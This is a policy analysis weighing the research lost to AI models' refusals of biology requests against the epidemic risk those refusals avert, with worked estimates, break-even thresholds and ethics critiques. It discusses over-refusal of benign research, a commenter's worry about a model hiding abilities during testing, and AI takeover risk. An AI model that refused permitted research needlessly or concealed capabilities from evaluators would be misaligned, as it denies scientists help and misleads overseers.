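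Anthropic introduced access for scientists after it introduced the blocks. Its *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers can for now use only Opus-class models, and that the company is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists its more capable Mythos-class models. That programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers vetted professionals less restrictive safeguards on several models. IntuitionLabs described the verification program as invite-only when Mythos 5.1 was current, but Anthropic has since let life scientists apply.

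Vetting works best for people an institution can vouch for. For example, Anthropic's separate offer of free seats for scientists is open to applicants who lead research at a university or non-profit, who can then add members of their laboratory. A similar rule for trusted access would leave out company scientists, independent researchers and students without a supervisor in the scheme. Doctors with an occasional research question, and programmers who work on disease data but don't call themselves biologists, might never apply. Scientists in countries where a company doesn't offer its models can't be approved, whatever their credentials.

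These gaps could matter most for public health in poorer countries, where fewer researchers work at institutions that an American company can easily check. Under the income weights discussed earlier, a dollar lost there would count about 15 times as much as the average dollar.

### A worked estimate

The following estimate covers one year of all AI companies' refusals of requests connected with biological and medical research, before any trusted access. The ranges are our assumptions, informed by the evidence above. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product).

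| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, value of a year's research | $0.15 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $11 trillion | Research spending to Clancy's health benefits |
| a, share that depends on AI | 3% | 6.7% | 15% | Assumed saving of seven hours a week, reduced for bottlenecks |
| f, share of that help refused | 1% | 4.5% | 20% | Benign prompts in RefusalBench, reduced for ordinary work |
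| u, share not recovered | 10% | 26% | 70% | Judgment |

For the high value of R, we counted only the health benefits in Clancy's realistic model, which supply 30 of the 69 points of return. This is a rough stand-in for biology and medicine, since some health gains come from other sciences and some biology raises incomes. The low value is the same share of research spending. It would be right if laboratories could replace lost help by hiring more people, because they would then lose only the wages. If skilled people are scarce, the high value is more accurate.

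The range for u is wide because researchers can get around a refusal in several ways. They can reword the request, accept a weaker model's answer, switch to another company's model or do the work by hand. Most of the models in RefusalBench would have answered the benign prompts, which suggests a low u. But the most capable models are often the ones that refuse, and if every company adopted the same rule, switching companies would not help.

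Multiplying the four low values gives $4.5 million a year, and multiplying the four high values gives $231 billion. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If we treat each range as the 90% credible interval of an independent lognormal distribution, the median of B is about $1 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $56 million to $19 billion. The mean is about $4.9 billion. Trusted access on the terms in the example above would reduce the mean to about $2.2 billion (our arithmetic).

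By our arithmetic, more than half of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale comes from R, and about a quarter from f. A company could narrow the estimate of f by publishing how often it refuses verified researchers, weighted by how they use the model. It could study u by asking those researchers what they did after a refusal. Neither step would settle R, which depends on how much people value benefits that arrive decades from now.

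For a single company, B would be smaller than these figures, since the company serves only some researchers and other companies' models remain available. For a single class of requests, the value could be far from proportional to the number of refusals. Virology, which Fable 5 still blocked after the August update, is the clearest case. Clancy's benefit estimates are based on what past research achieved, so they exclude the extra value that vaccines and diagnostic tests would have if engineered epidemics became more common. If refusals slow the development of these tools, the estimate omits a loss that grows with the danger the refusals are meant to reduce.

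## Turning the figures into a refusal threshold

The expected loss varies widely depending on which published figures we multiply. The expert survey gives a rise of 1.2 percentage points in annual risk. Multiplying that by the survey's minimum toll of 100,000 deaths and the lowest value per death in Righetti's appendix, $1.3 million, gives an expected loss of $1.6 billion a year. Using his average toll of 2.5 million deaths and his main value of $8.75 million per death gives $263 billion a year, 168 times as much (our arithmetic).

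Refusals avoid a share s of that loss, and they are worthwhile if the amount avoided exceeds B, the value of the help that researchers lose. Our estimate of B had a mean of $4.9 billion a year. Even perfect refusals would cost more than they saved if the loss were the smaller figure, but with the larger figure they would break even by removing 1.9% of the added risk (our arithmetic).

The smaller figure is too low, because 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic that counts in the survey, not the average one. Both figures also use a value per life that is inconsistent with our estimate of B, which is based on Clancy's values (equivalent to $3 million per epidemic death). At that value, refusing breaks even when it prevents about 1,600 expected deaths a year. The table shows what share of the added risk refusals would have to remove to break even (our arithmetic).

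| Source of the added probability | Percentage points a year | Deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths a year | Break-even value of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial's 1.42-fold gain, applied to everyone in Righetti's model | 0.067 | 2.5 million | 1,700 | 98% |
| Superforecasters, virology test | 0.32 | 2.5 million | 8,000 | 20% |
| Righetti's coaching scenario | 0.9 | 2.5 million | 22,500 | 7.3% |
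| Experts, virology test | 1.2 | 2.5 million | 30,000 | 5.4% |
| Experts, virology test, minimum toll | 1.2 | 100,000 | 1,200 | Over 100% |

The mean increase fitted to Righetti's intervals is 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year. If we use that figure, the break-even value of s falls to between 2% and 3%.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

Suppose every closed model refused perfectly and 80% of the people they turned away went to an open model, so that refusals removed 20% of the added risk. In Righetti's coaching scenario, refusing would then avoid $13.5 billion a year, almost three times B. In the next table, we change one input at a time and calculate the value at which refusing stops being worthwhile.

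| Input | Value used | Break-even value | Range in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δp, added yearly probability | 0.9 points | 0.33 points | 0.067 to 1.2 points |
| s, share of it that refusals remove | 20% | 7.3% | No direct estimate |
| D, mean deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 0.1 to 10 million |
| V, value of avoiding one death | $3 million | $1.1 million | $1.3 to $14.1 million |
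| B, value of lost help | $4.9 billion | $13.5 billion | $0.06 to $19 billion |

V is the only input that cannot reverse the answer by itself within its range. It has even less influence than the table suggests, because a lower value per death would also lower the health benefits counted in B. The choice of forecasters matters more here, although the value of a life attracts much of the controversy. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.32 points is just below the break-even value, while the experts' estimate of 1.2 points is far above it.

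Smaller errors can also reverse the decision if they combine. Halving either Δp or s would leave refusing worthwhile, but halving both would cut its benefit to $3.4 billion, less than B.

Calculating one total for all biology requests can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose refusing a narrow class of questions provides 90% of the protection in this example and causes 10% of the lost research. Refusing that class avoids $12.2 billion of harm at a cost of $0.5 billion. Refusing all other biology requests avoids $1.4 billion of harm at a cost of $4.4 billion. Refusing both yields a net gain of $8.6 billion, so the total supports a blanket refusal, but refusing only the narrow class would yield $11.7 billion (our arithmetic).

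### A rule for one request

The smallest possible class is a single request. Let q be the chance that the person asking is malicious, b the benefit of answering an honest user, and h the expected harm of answering a malicious one. Refusing is worth zero, and answering is worth (1 − q) × b − q × h on average. Answering does more harm than good when q × h is larger than (1 − q) × b, so the model should refuse if

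**q > b ÷ (b + h)**

Suppose an answer is worth $10 to an honest user, and giving it to a malicious user raises the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people by one in a million. That is 2.5 expected deaths. If each death is valued at $8.75 million, the expected harm h is $21.9 million, and the model should refuse if more than about one in 2.2 million people asking are malicious. If each death is valued at $1.3 million, the threshold is one in 325,000 (our arithmetic).

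The threshold depends on the subject of the question and on what an honest user would lose from a refusal. If an answer about mitochondria added only one in a trillion to the chance of an epidemic, h would be about $22, and the model should refuse only if the chance that the user was malicious exceeded 31% (our arithmetic). If a scientist would lose $1,000 and h were $21.9 million, the threshold would be about one in 22,000.

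No classifier can measure a probability as small as one in two million. A company could more plausibly estimate how much more often malicious users ask a given kind of question than honest users do. Suppose people ask AI models 10 billion biology questions a year, an invented figure. The harm in Righetti's coaching scenario then averages about $20 per question if each death is valued at $8.75 million, or $3 if it is valued at $1.3 million. This average doesn't depend on how many questions each attacker asks. If a kind of question is *k* times as common among malicious users as among honest ones, and each malicious request does equal harm, the expected harm from a question of that kind is about *k* times the average.

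The model should refuse a question worth $10 to a scientist once *k* exceeds 3.4 at the lower value per death, or 0.5 at the higher value. The 0.5 threshold would rule out even questions that the two groups ask equally often. For a question worth $1,000, the thresholds rise to about 340 and 50 (our arithmetic). A classifier that checks only for dangerous words estimates something like *k* and ignores *b*, so it would refuse too many of the questions that matter most to researchers.

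Trusted access works by lowering q. Anthropic's February risk report describes a large life sciences company that can exempt up to 10,000 users from the biology classifiers, with a few hundred more exemptions elsewhere. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees who need it at large organisations, rather than the whole organisation, which should lower q further. But vetted users are often more skilled than the public, so h may be higher for the few who are malicious.

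The rule treats each answer as if it had a separate effect. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so one answer might add almost nothing until combined with the others. A company that judged every message alone could approve each one and still give someone a dangerous amount of help. Applying the rule to a whole account or project avoids this, but the company must then keep and analyse more of its users' conversations.

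### Expected value, ceilings and precaution

Safety regulators often start by setting a limit on risk instead of comparing costs and benefits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how such limits work in other industries and ask whether AI companies should adopt them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

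Between the two nuclear limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule favours safety, since a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory. Critics call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

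In the table, we apply the nuclear limits to the risk that AI adds, spread over eight billion people, and compare the result with the expected-value test.

| Added expected deaths a year | Added yearly risk per person | Expected value, if refusals remove 20% | Nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.15 in a million | Answer | Answer |
| 8,000 | 1 in a million | Almost even | On the lower limit |
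| 22,500 | 2.8 in a million | Refuse | Refuse unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| 30,000 | 3.8 in a million | Refuse | Refuse unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |

The two tests agree here, but they won't always. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, a company would have to refuse in Righetti's coaching scenario even if refusing removed only 0.8% of the added risk, whereas the expected-value test requires refusal only if it removes at least 7.3%. By contrast, the nuclear limits would allow a company to answer whenever the added risk was below one in a million, even if refusing cost almost nothing.

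The upper nuclear limit makes little sense for a worldwide hazard. If everyone alive faced a one in 10,000 risk of death each year, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, which no regulator would call tolerable. Regulators designed the limit for a plant whose risk falls mainly on people living nearby. They also use limits that set a maximum frequency for each size of accident, and Koessler and colleagues find these more common than single limits for risks of death. A limit of this kind for AI could allow a smaller increase in the chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people than of one that kills 10,000.

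The aviation limit has a different problem, which is that the result depends on which hours we count. One failure per billion hours, applied to an AI service that runs all year, allows a yearly probability of 0.0009%, about a thousandth of the 0.9 percentage points in Righetti's scenario. If we count hours of use instead, the limit would allow 52 catastrophes a year for a billion people using AI for an hour a week (our arithmetic). An airliner's flight-hours measure how long its passengers are exposed to the danger, but neither hours of service nor hours of use measure exposure to an epidemic, which threatens people who have never used AI.

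Under a precautionary rule, a company acts against a serious harm it cannot rule out, without waiting for a reliable estimate of its probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, contains such a rule. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

A precautionary estimate could use the upper end of the credible interval. For Righetti's coaching scenario, that is 305,000 deaths a year, or $915 billion at $3 million each, so refusals would be worthwhile if they removed at least 0.5% of the added risk. But the loss to research, B, is uncertain too. Multiplying the highest value of every input gave $231 billion for B, which would require refusals to remove at least 25% of the added risk (our arithmetic). If refusals might also delay a vaccine, the same caution could favour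 answering. Precaution clearly favours one choice only when the other choice alone could lead to a catastrophe.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide whether a company releases a system. They recommend that a company first choose the level of risk it will accept, then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which a system would exceed it. The company would then test its systems mainly against that capability threshold, because capability is much easier to measure than risk. They want the risk limit to be only one of the considerations used to set the threshold.

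Righetti's model gives a rough threshold if we set the limit at the break-even value found above, a rise of 0.33 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic. Each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates raises that chance by about 0.031 points if nothing else changes, so AI would reach the limit by raising their success rate by about 10.5 points. But Righetti also expects AI to help other groups and encourage more people to try. If those effects grew in proportion, AI would reach the limit by raising the graduates' success rate by only about 4.4 points (our arithmetic).

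The Active Site trial's confidence interval extended to about 7 points in favour of AI. Allowing for the differences between its participants and Righetti's science graduates, this is evidence that mid-2025 models were below a threshold of 10.5 points, but not that they were below one of 4.4. Whether the models passed would therefore depend on judgments about other people's behaviour that the trial did not test.

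One argument for starting with a risk limit is that it lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking may accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They acknowledge that a company that cannot change the limit has a stronger reason to produce a low risk estimate instead. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit.

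### The thresholds companies use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts aviation and nuclear power, which have numerical limits, with AI companies, which mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but can't be enforced consistently without numbers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to giving a figure. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti concludes that his coaching scenario meets this definition, since its expected harm is 12,000 deaths or about $100 billion a year.

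That comparison does not hold as it stands, because OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome, while Righetti's figure is a size multiplied by a probability. The deaths in one average epidemic in his model would be valued at $21.9 trillion, more than 200 times his $100 billion mark, however unlikely the epidemic was. If size were the only test, the epidemics possible without AI would already qualify. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability accounts for probability with the word "significantly", since it covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Righetti's comparison in effect defines that word. Under his comparison, a model could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by up to 0.46 percentage points before the increase counted as significant (our arithmetic). OpenAI does not say in either of its two frameworks that it would accept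 such an increase.

The comparison also depends on wording. "Hundreds of billions" suggests at least $200 billion, but his scenario comes to $105 billion. His baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year could already count as "thousands", even without AI. His other comparison, with the UK's National Risk Register, is sounder because the register rates likelihood and impact separately.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. OpenAI has since revised its approach and now considers the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

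The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower severity threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of biological harm, but the framework gives no maximum probability. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

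The definition in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) most resembles the left-hand side of the cost-benefit inequality. A model reaches its critical level for biology if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm correctly combines probability and size, but Google does not say how much harm counts as severe. It accepts the remaining risk if its safeguards are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and it considers whether other public models offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards.

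Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes furthest in requiring a comparison of costs and benefits. Each of the company's risk reports must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but the policy doesn't require a figure for either. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level" and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The current version no longer promises to bring Anthropic's absolute risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do.

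None of the three 2026 frameworks sets a maximum yearly probability or a maximum number of expected deaths from biological misuse. They also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For new types of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore have three different values of Δp.

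Companies set numerical limits on some tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to draft plans on paper. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times. It applied its stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. No published work converts the 2.8 limit into a number of deaths, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too strict or too lax.

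Ratings in words are hard to check when circumstances change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's blocking classifiers. The August 2026 risk report that covers this gap also raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Those words don't show whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold. With a published break-even value, readers could at least ask whether the increase was large enough to affect the decision.

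### A published attempt at the whole calculation

Few people have published estimates of both sides for a real decision. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written after the launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, does so for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It compares releasing the models' weights with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Users can remove refusals from an open model, so this comparison comes close to estimating the value of all of a closed model's refusals.

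The post estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that open release would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of these come from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. By our arithmetic, a chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from such pandemics alone would take about 0.33%. The post also suggests that one attack might inspire others, which could account for part of the difference.

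If each death is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that loss, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model would. According to the post, this extra gain is doubtful, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighs against releasing the weights.

The post then reverses this verdict by adding the risk that AI systems take over from humans, which it puts at about 30%. It estimates expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. The post argues that open models reduce this danger by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by making society more aware of what AI can do, and that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological attacks. Even so, it does not recommend campaigning for open release, which it describes as "a large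 tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. It also advises people mainly concerned about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases.

The post does not estimate how much open models reduce the risk of takeover. A small reduction would be enough, because the expected toll of 20% of humanity is 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000 (our arithmetic). Nobody could measure an effect that small, or establish whether open release raised or lowered the toll.

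Several commenters argued that the effect could be negative or the benefit small. One feared that a company might release a dangerous model that had hidden its abilities during testing. Another said that safety researchers worked mostly with small open models and had barely used the largest ones. If so, companies could provide most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. The post's author replied that researchers do use some fairly large models, but agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

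Commenters also disagreed about the estimated deaths. One pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods already open to them, which suggests that few would try to start a pandemic. The author replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small. Another commenter thought the 0.1% was too low.

The post lists developments that would change its conclusion. Open release would become harder to defend if models could speed up AI research by about half, spread and sustain themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. The benefits of open release would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Removing virology from a model's training data might cut the danger by a factor of two or three, and much better DNA screening could eliminate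 most of it for models at this level of ability. A threefold cut would lower expected deaths to about 33,000 a year and the ordinary economic benefits needed to justify release to between $33 billion and $330 billion (our arithmetic).

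## Whether the calculation reveals value judgments or moves them

People who want AI companies to publish cost-benefit calculations expect this to reveal the value judgments behind a refusal. Critics expect those judgments to move into the calculation's inputs, where few readers will notice them.

### The argument for transparency

The argument for transparency has three premises: every refusal rule already trades some deaths against some lost research, other people can contest the trade if a company states it, and a company that has stated its values can apply them consistently.

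In the previous section's worked example, refusals cost $4.9 billion a year and prevent 4,500 expected deaths. A company that refuses on those terms acts as if preventing a death were worth at least $1.1 million, and one that answers acts as if it were worth less. If the superforecasters are right about the added risk, the same refusals prevent only 1,600 expected deaths, and the implied minimum rises to $3.1 million. With the gain measured in the Active Site trial, it is more than $14 million (our arithmetic). Even if a company never names a figure, any threshold it chooses is consistent with some figures and not others. This reasoning assumes that the company is concerned only with deaths and lost research. If it refuses because it thinks helping would be wrong, its refusal doesn't imply a dollar value for preventing a death.

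A trade-off is easier to dispute when it is stated explicitly. If a company estimated publicly that the lost research was worth $4.9 billion, a virologist could reply that the figure leaves out vaccines against engineered epidemics.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a psychological argument in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, and they often overlook the dangers that a precaution creates. Adding up the costs and benefits corrects for this. An engineered epidemic is easier to picture than a vaccine that arrives two years late because a model refused to help.

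Sunstein also argues that the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains the argument with Sunstein's example of genetically modified crops. Growing them might do serious damage, but not growing them might allow a famine, so the principle forbids both. It would likewise forbid an AI company both to answer biology questions and to refuse them, because either might cause serious harm.

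Consistency matters because a company makes many refusal rules. In the earlier two-class example of biology requests, refusing the narrow, dangerous class cost about $120,000 per death prevented. Refusing everything else cost about $9.8 million per death prevented, 81 times as much (our arithmetic). A company that refused both classes without calculating these costs might never notice the difference.

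### The argument for relocation

Critics reply that the answer depends on value choices in the inputs, and that evidence cannot settle those choices. Anyone who accepts the answer then accepts the values too, perhaps without knowing what they are.

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling make this case against cost-benefit analysis of health and environmental rules in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that the method looks transparent but is so technical that only specialists can follow it, which shuts out the citizens whose lives are at stake. Righetti's report gives their argument some support. Its executive summary estimates the added harm of his coaching scenario at about $100 billion a year but omits the value of $8.75 million per death used to calculate it. A careful reader could estimate that value by dividing $100 billion by the 12,000 deaths, but most readers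 will remember only the total.

A deeper version of the criticism is that establishing the facts also requires value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

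In the Active Site trial, for example, the usual 5% limit on P values guarded against false alarms, but with so few successes the trial had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds (our arithmetic). A convention that tolerates many more missed effects than false alarms may suit research in which a false discovery wastes years of work, but it suits a safety test less well, because there a missed effect is the more dangerous error.

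The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else, as forecasters do when they estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic. Rudner had anticipated this reply. Someone who reports a probability of 0.3% must first accept that the evidence supports 0.3% rather than 1%, and that judgment carries the same risk of error. Righetti faced this choice when he set trained biologists' rate of attempting an attack below the survey's range, because he suspected that some respondents had misread the question. If he was wrong, the model's estimate of the danger is too low, but using the survey's figure would have made it too high if the respondents were wrong.

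Publishing a range instead of a single number reduces this problem, because readers can choose the end that suits their own view of how serious each kind of error would be. But the analyst still decides how wide the range should be, so some of the problem remains.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) how early such choices arise. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. How they classified the doubtful cases affected every later estimate of a safe dose. Douglas later argued that the consequences of a mistake may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but must never count as evidence themselves. An AI company may demand stronger proof that a model is safe because an epidemic would be terrible, but it may not treat its wish to sell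 the model as evidence of safety.

People who agreed on all the facts would still have to choose how to treat risk. Selgelid illustrates this with an invented decision about gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to help prepare for natural pandemics. Without the research, a natural pandemic has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, which gives 10 million expected deaths. With it, better control measures bring the expected total down to 9.66 million, but there is a 0.1% chance that a laboratory-made pathogen kills at least a billion people. Counting expected deaths favours the research. By our arithmetic, treating each death in the billion-death outcomes as 18% worse than other deaths would reverse the answer. Selgelid holds that reasonable people can disagree about how much risk aversion is right, and no experiment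 could show that 18% is too much.

### The choices inside each input

Whether critics are right about a given input depends on whether the estimate states the value judgment behind it, whether we can separate that judgment from the facts, and whether it changes the result.

| Choice | Do the estimates state it? | Can we separate it from the facts? | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
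| Minimum deaths for an epidemic to count | Yes | Yes, it is a definition | Only if someone uses the minimum as the average |
| Median or mean | Not clearly | Yes | Yes, it changes Righetti's added deaths four- to sixfold |
| Size of the largest epidemics | Partly, through an upper limit | No | Yes |
| Value of avoiding one death | Yes, though often far from the headline total | Mostly | Not by itself, within its published range |
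| Whose benefits count | Clancy does, company frameworks mostly do not | Yes | Yes |
| Share of added risk that refusals remove | Rarely | Only after choosing what to compare | Yes |

The minimum number of deaths matters little if the analyst estimates the mean properly, even though leaving smaller outbreaks out of the sum looks like a value choice. In the earlier fat-tailed example with a limit of 10 million deaths, raising the minimum from 10,000 to 100,000 would exclude 68% of epidemics but only 3.5% of the deaths (our arithmetic).

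The choice between median and mean matters more, and it is harder to notice because Righetti calls his medians "expected deaths". Using the median means ignoring how bad the worst outcomes are, and anyone who wants to do that should have to defend it.

The critics' argument is strongest for epidemics larger than any on record, because the analyst has to judge how much weight to give them. That judgment is partly about biology and partly about whether overestimating the danger would be worse than underestimating it. Analysts who disagree about the weight may not know which of these they disagree about.

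Whose benefits to count is a moral choice that an analyst can make explicit, as Clancy did by publishing two models. The return on science is almost five times as large in the model that counts people who are never born as a loss. If the value of lost research rose by the same factor, it would reach about $24 billion a year in the worked example, above the $13.5 billion at which refusing stops being worthwhile (our arithmetic). But anyone who counts people who are never born must also count the descendants that epidemic victims would have had, which raises the value of refusing. Readers can check a published model to see whether the analyst applied the choice to both sides.

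The share of risk that refusals remove depends on a choice about responsibility, even though it seems purely factual. In the example with four equally capable companies, the first to refuse removed 12.5% of the added risk and the last removed 62.5%, although each behaved the same way. A company can take its competitors' conduct as given and count the effect of its own decision, or it can ask what would happen if every company followed its rule. It can use evidence to estimate either figure, but not to decide which one to use.

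The argument that the calculation moves value judgments rather than revealing them holds for only some inputs. Readers can quickly replace the value of avoiding a death with their own figure, but they can't do the same for the tail of the distribution or the effect of refusals unless the analyst explains how each number was derived.

### What the sum leaves out

Some moral concerns, such as consent, do not appear in any input. Economists infer the value of a statistical life partly from the extra pay of workers in dangerous jobs, but the people an epidemic would kill have not agreed to take a risk for pay. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that even the workers' wages are poor evidence of how much they value their lives, because many take dangerous jobs to support their families and have few alternatives.

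Consent cannot mean that every person has a veto, because refusing also exposes people to risks they did not choose, such as a disease that research might have cured. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a weaker condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. On this view, whether a company may answer dangerous questions depends partly on whether the resulting medicines will reach people who have never used AI, which a worldwide total of costs and benefits does not show.

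Adding up outcomes also leaves out a person's responsibility for harm they help others do. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this in 1973 with George, a chemist who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will do it. If only outcomes count, he should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

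A company faces a similar choice when every user it blocks can get the same help from a competitor. Its refusals then remove none of the added risk, so the cost-benefit inequality favours answering. Someone who believes it is wrong to help a murderer, even if others would help him anyway, would still refuse. The objection to refusing is that it denies help to honest scientists to keep the company's conscience clean. The comparison with George is imperfect, because he knows what his work is for, while a company answering millions of people does not know which of them, if any, is dangerous.

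In *Philosophical Problems in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2007), Hansson objects that the method lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, even if the loser receives nothing. Selgelid's analysis includes a principle of justice that makes research harder to defend if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit or will not be compensated. He quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo, who expected the benefits of gain-of-function research to go disproportionately to people in wealthier countries with better health care. Weighting gains and losses by income can make the total reflect such differences, but it does not compensate the people who lose.

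A cost-benefit test may also compare too few options. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, draw on the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people. The Code permits an experiment that endangers life only if the benefits are large enough and safer methods could not achieve them. If a company compared only answering everyone with refusing everyone, answering everyone might pass the test even though answering only trusted users would preserve most of the research at much less risk.

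An analyst could try to include these concerns by adding a penalty for deaths that people did not consent to or that a company helped cause. But the size of the penalty would have to come from the moral view that the calculation was supposed to inform.

### The gain-of-function dispute

Scientists had a public argument of this kind about gain-of-function research between 2014 and 2016. In 2012, two groups published experiments in which modified bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. After safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function work in October 2014 while it studied the risks and benefits. The main fear was a laboratory accident, so the researchers had a record of past infections among laboratory workers to draw on, which forecasters of AI misuse lack.

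Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (December 2014) called for a quantitative assessment and gave an example. American high-containment laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. Multiplying this rate by the chance of worldwide spread and the likely number of deaths gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this research.

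Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same data and calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table compares the estimates and includes two more by Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one using Fouchier's figure for infections and the other using figures from Gryphon Scientific, the firm NIH hired to assess the research.

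| Estimate | Yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory | Chance that it then spreads | Deaths in a pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 2 million–1.4 billion | 2,000–1.4 million |
| Fouchier | 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 0.0001% | 10% | 140 million | 14 |
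| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 90 million | 16.4 |

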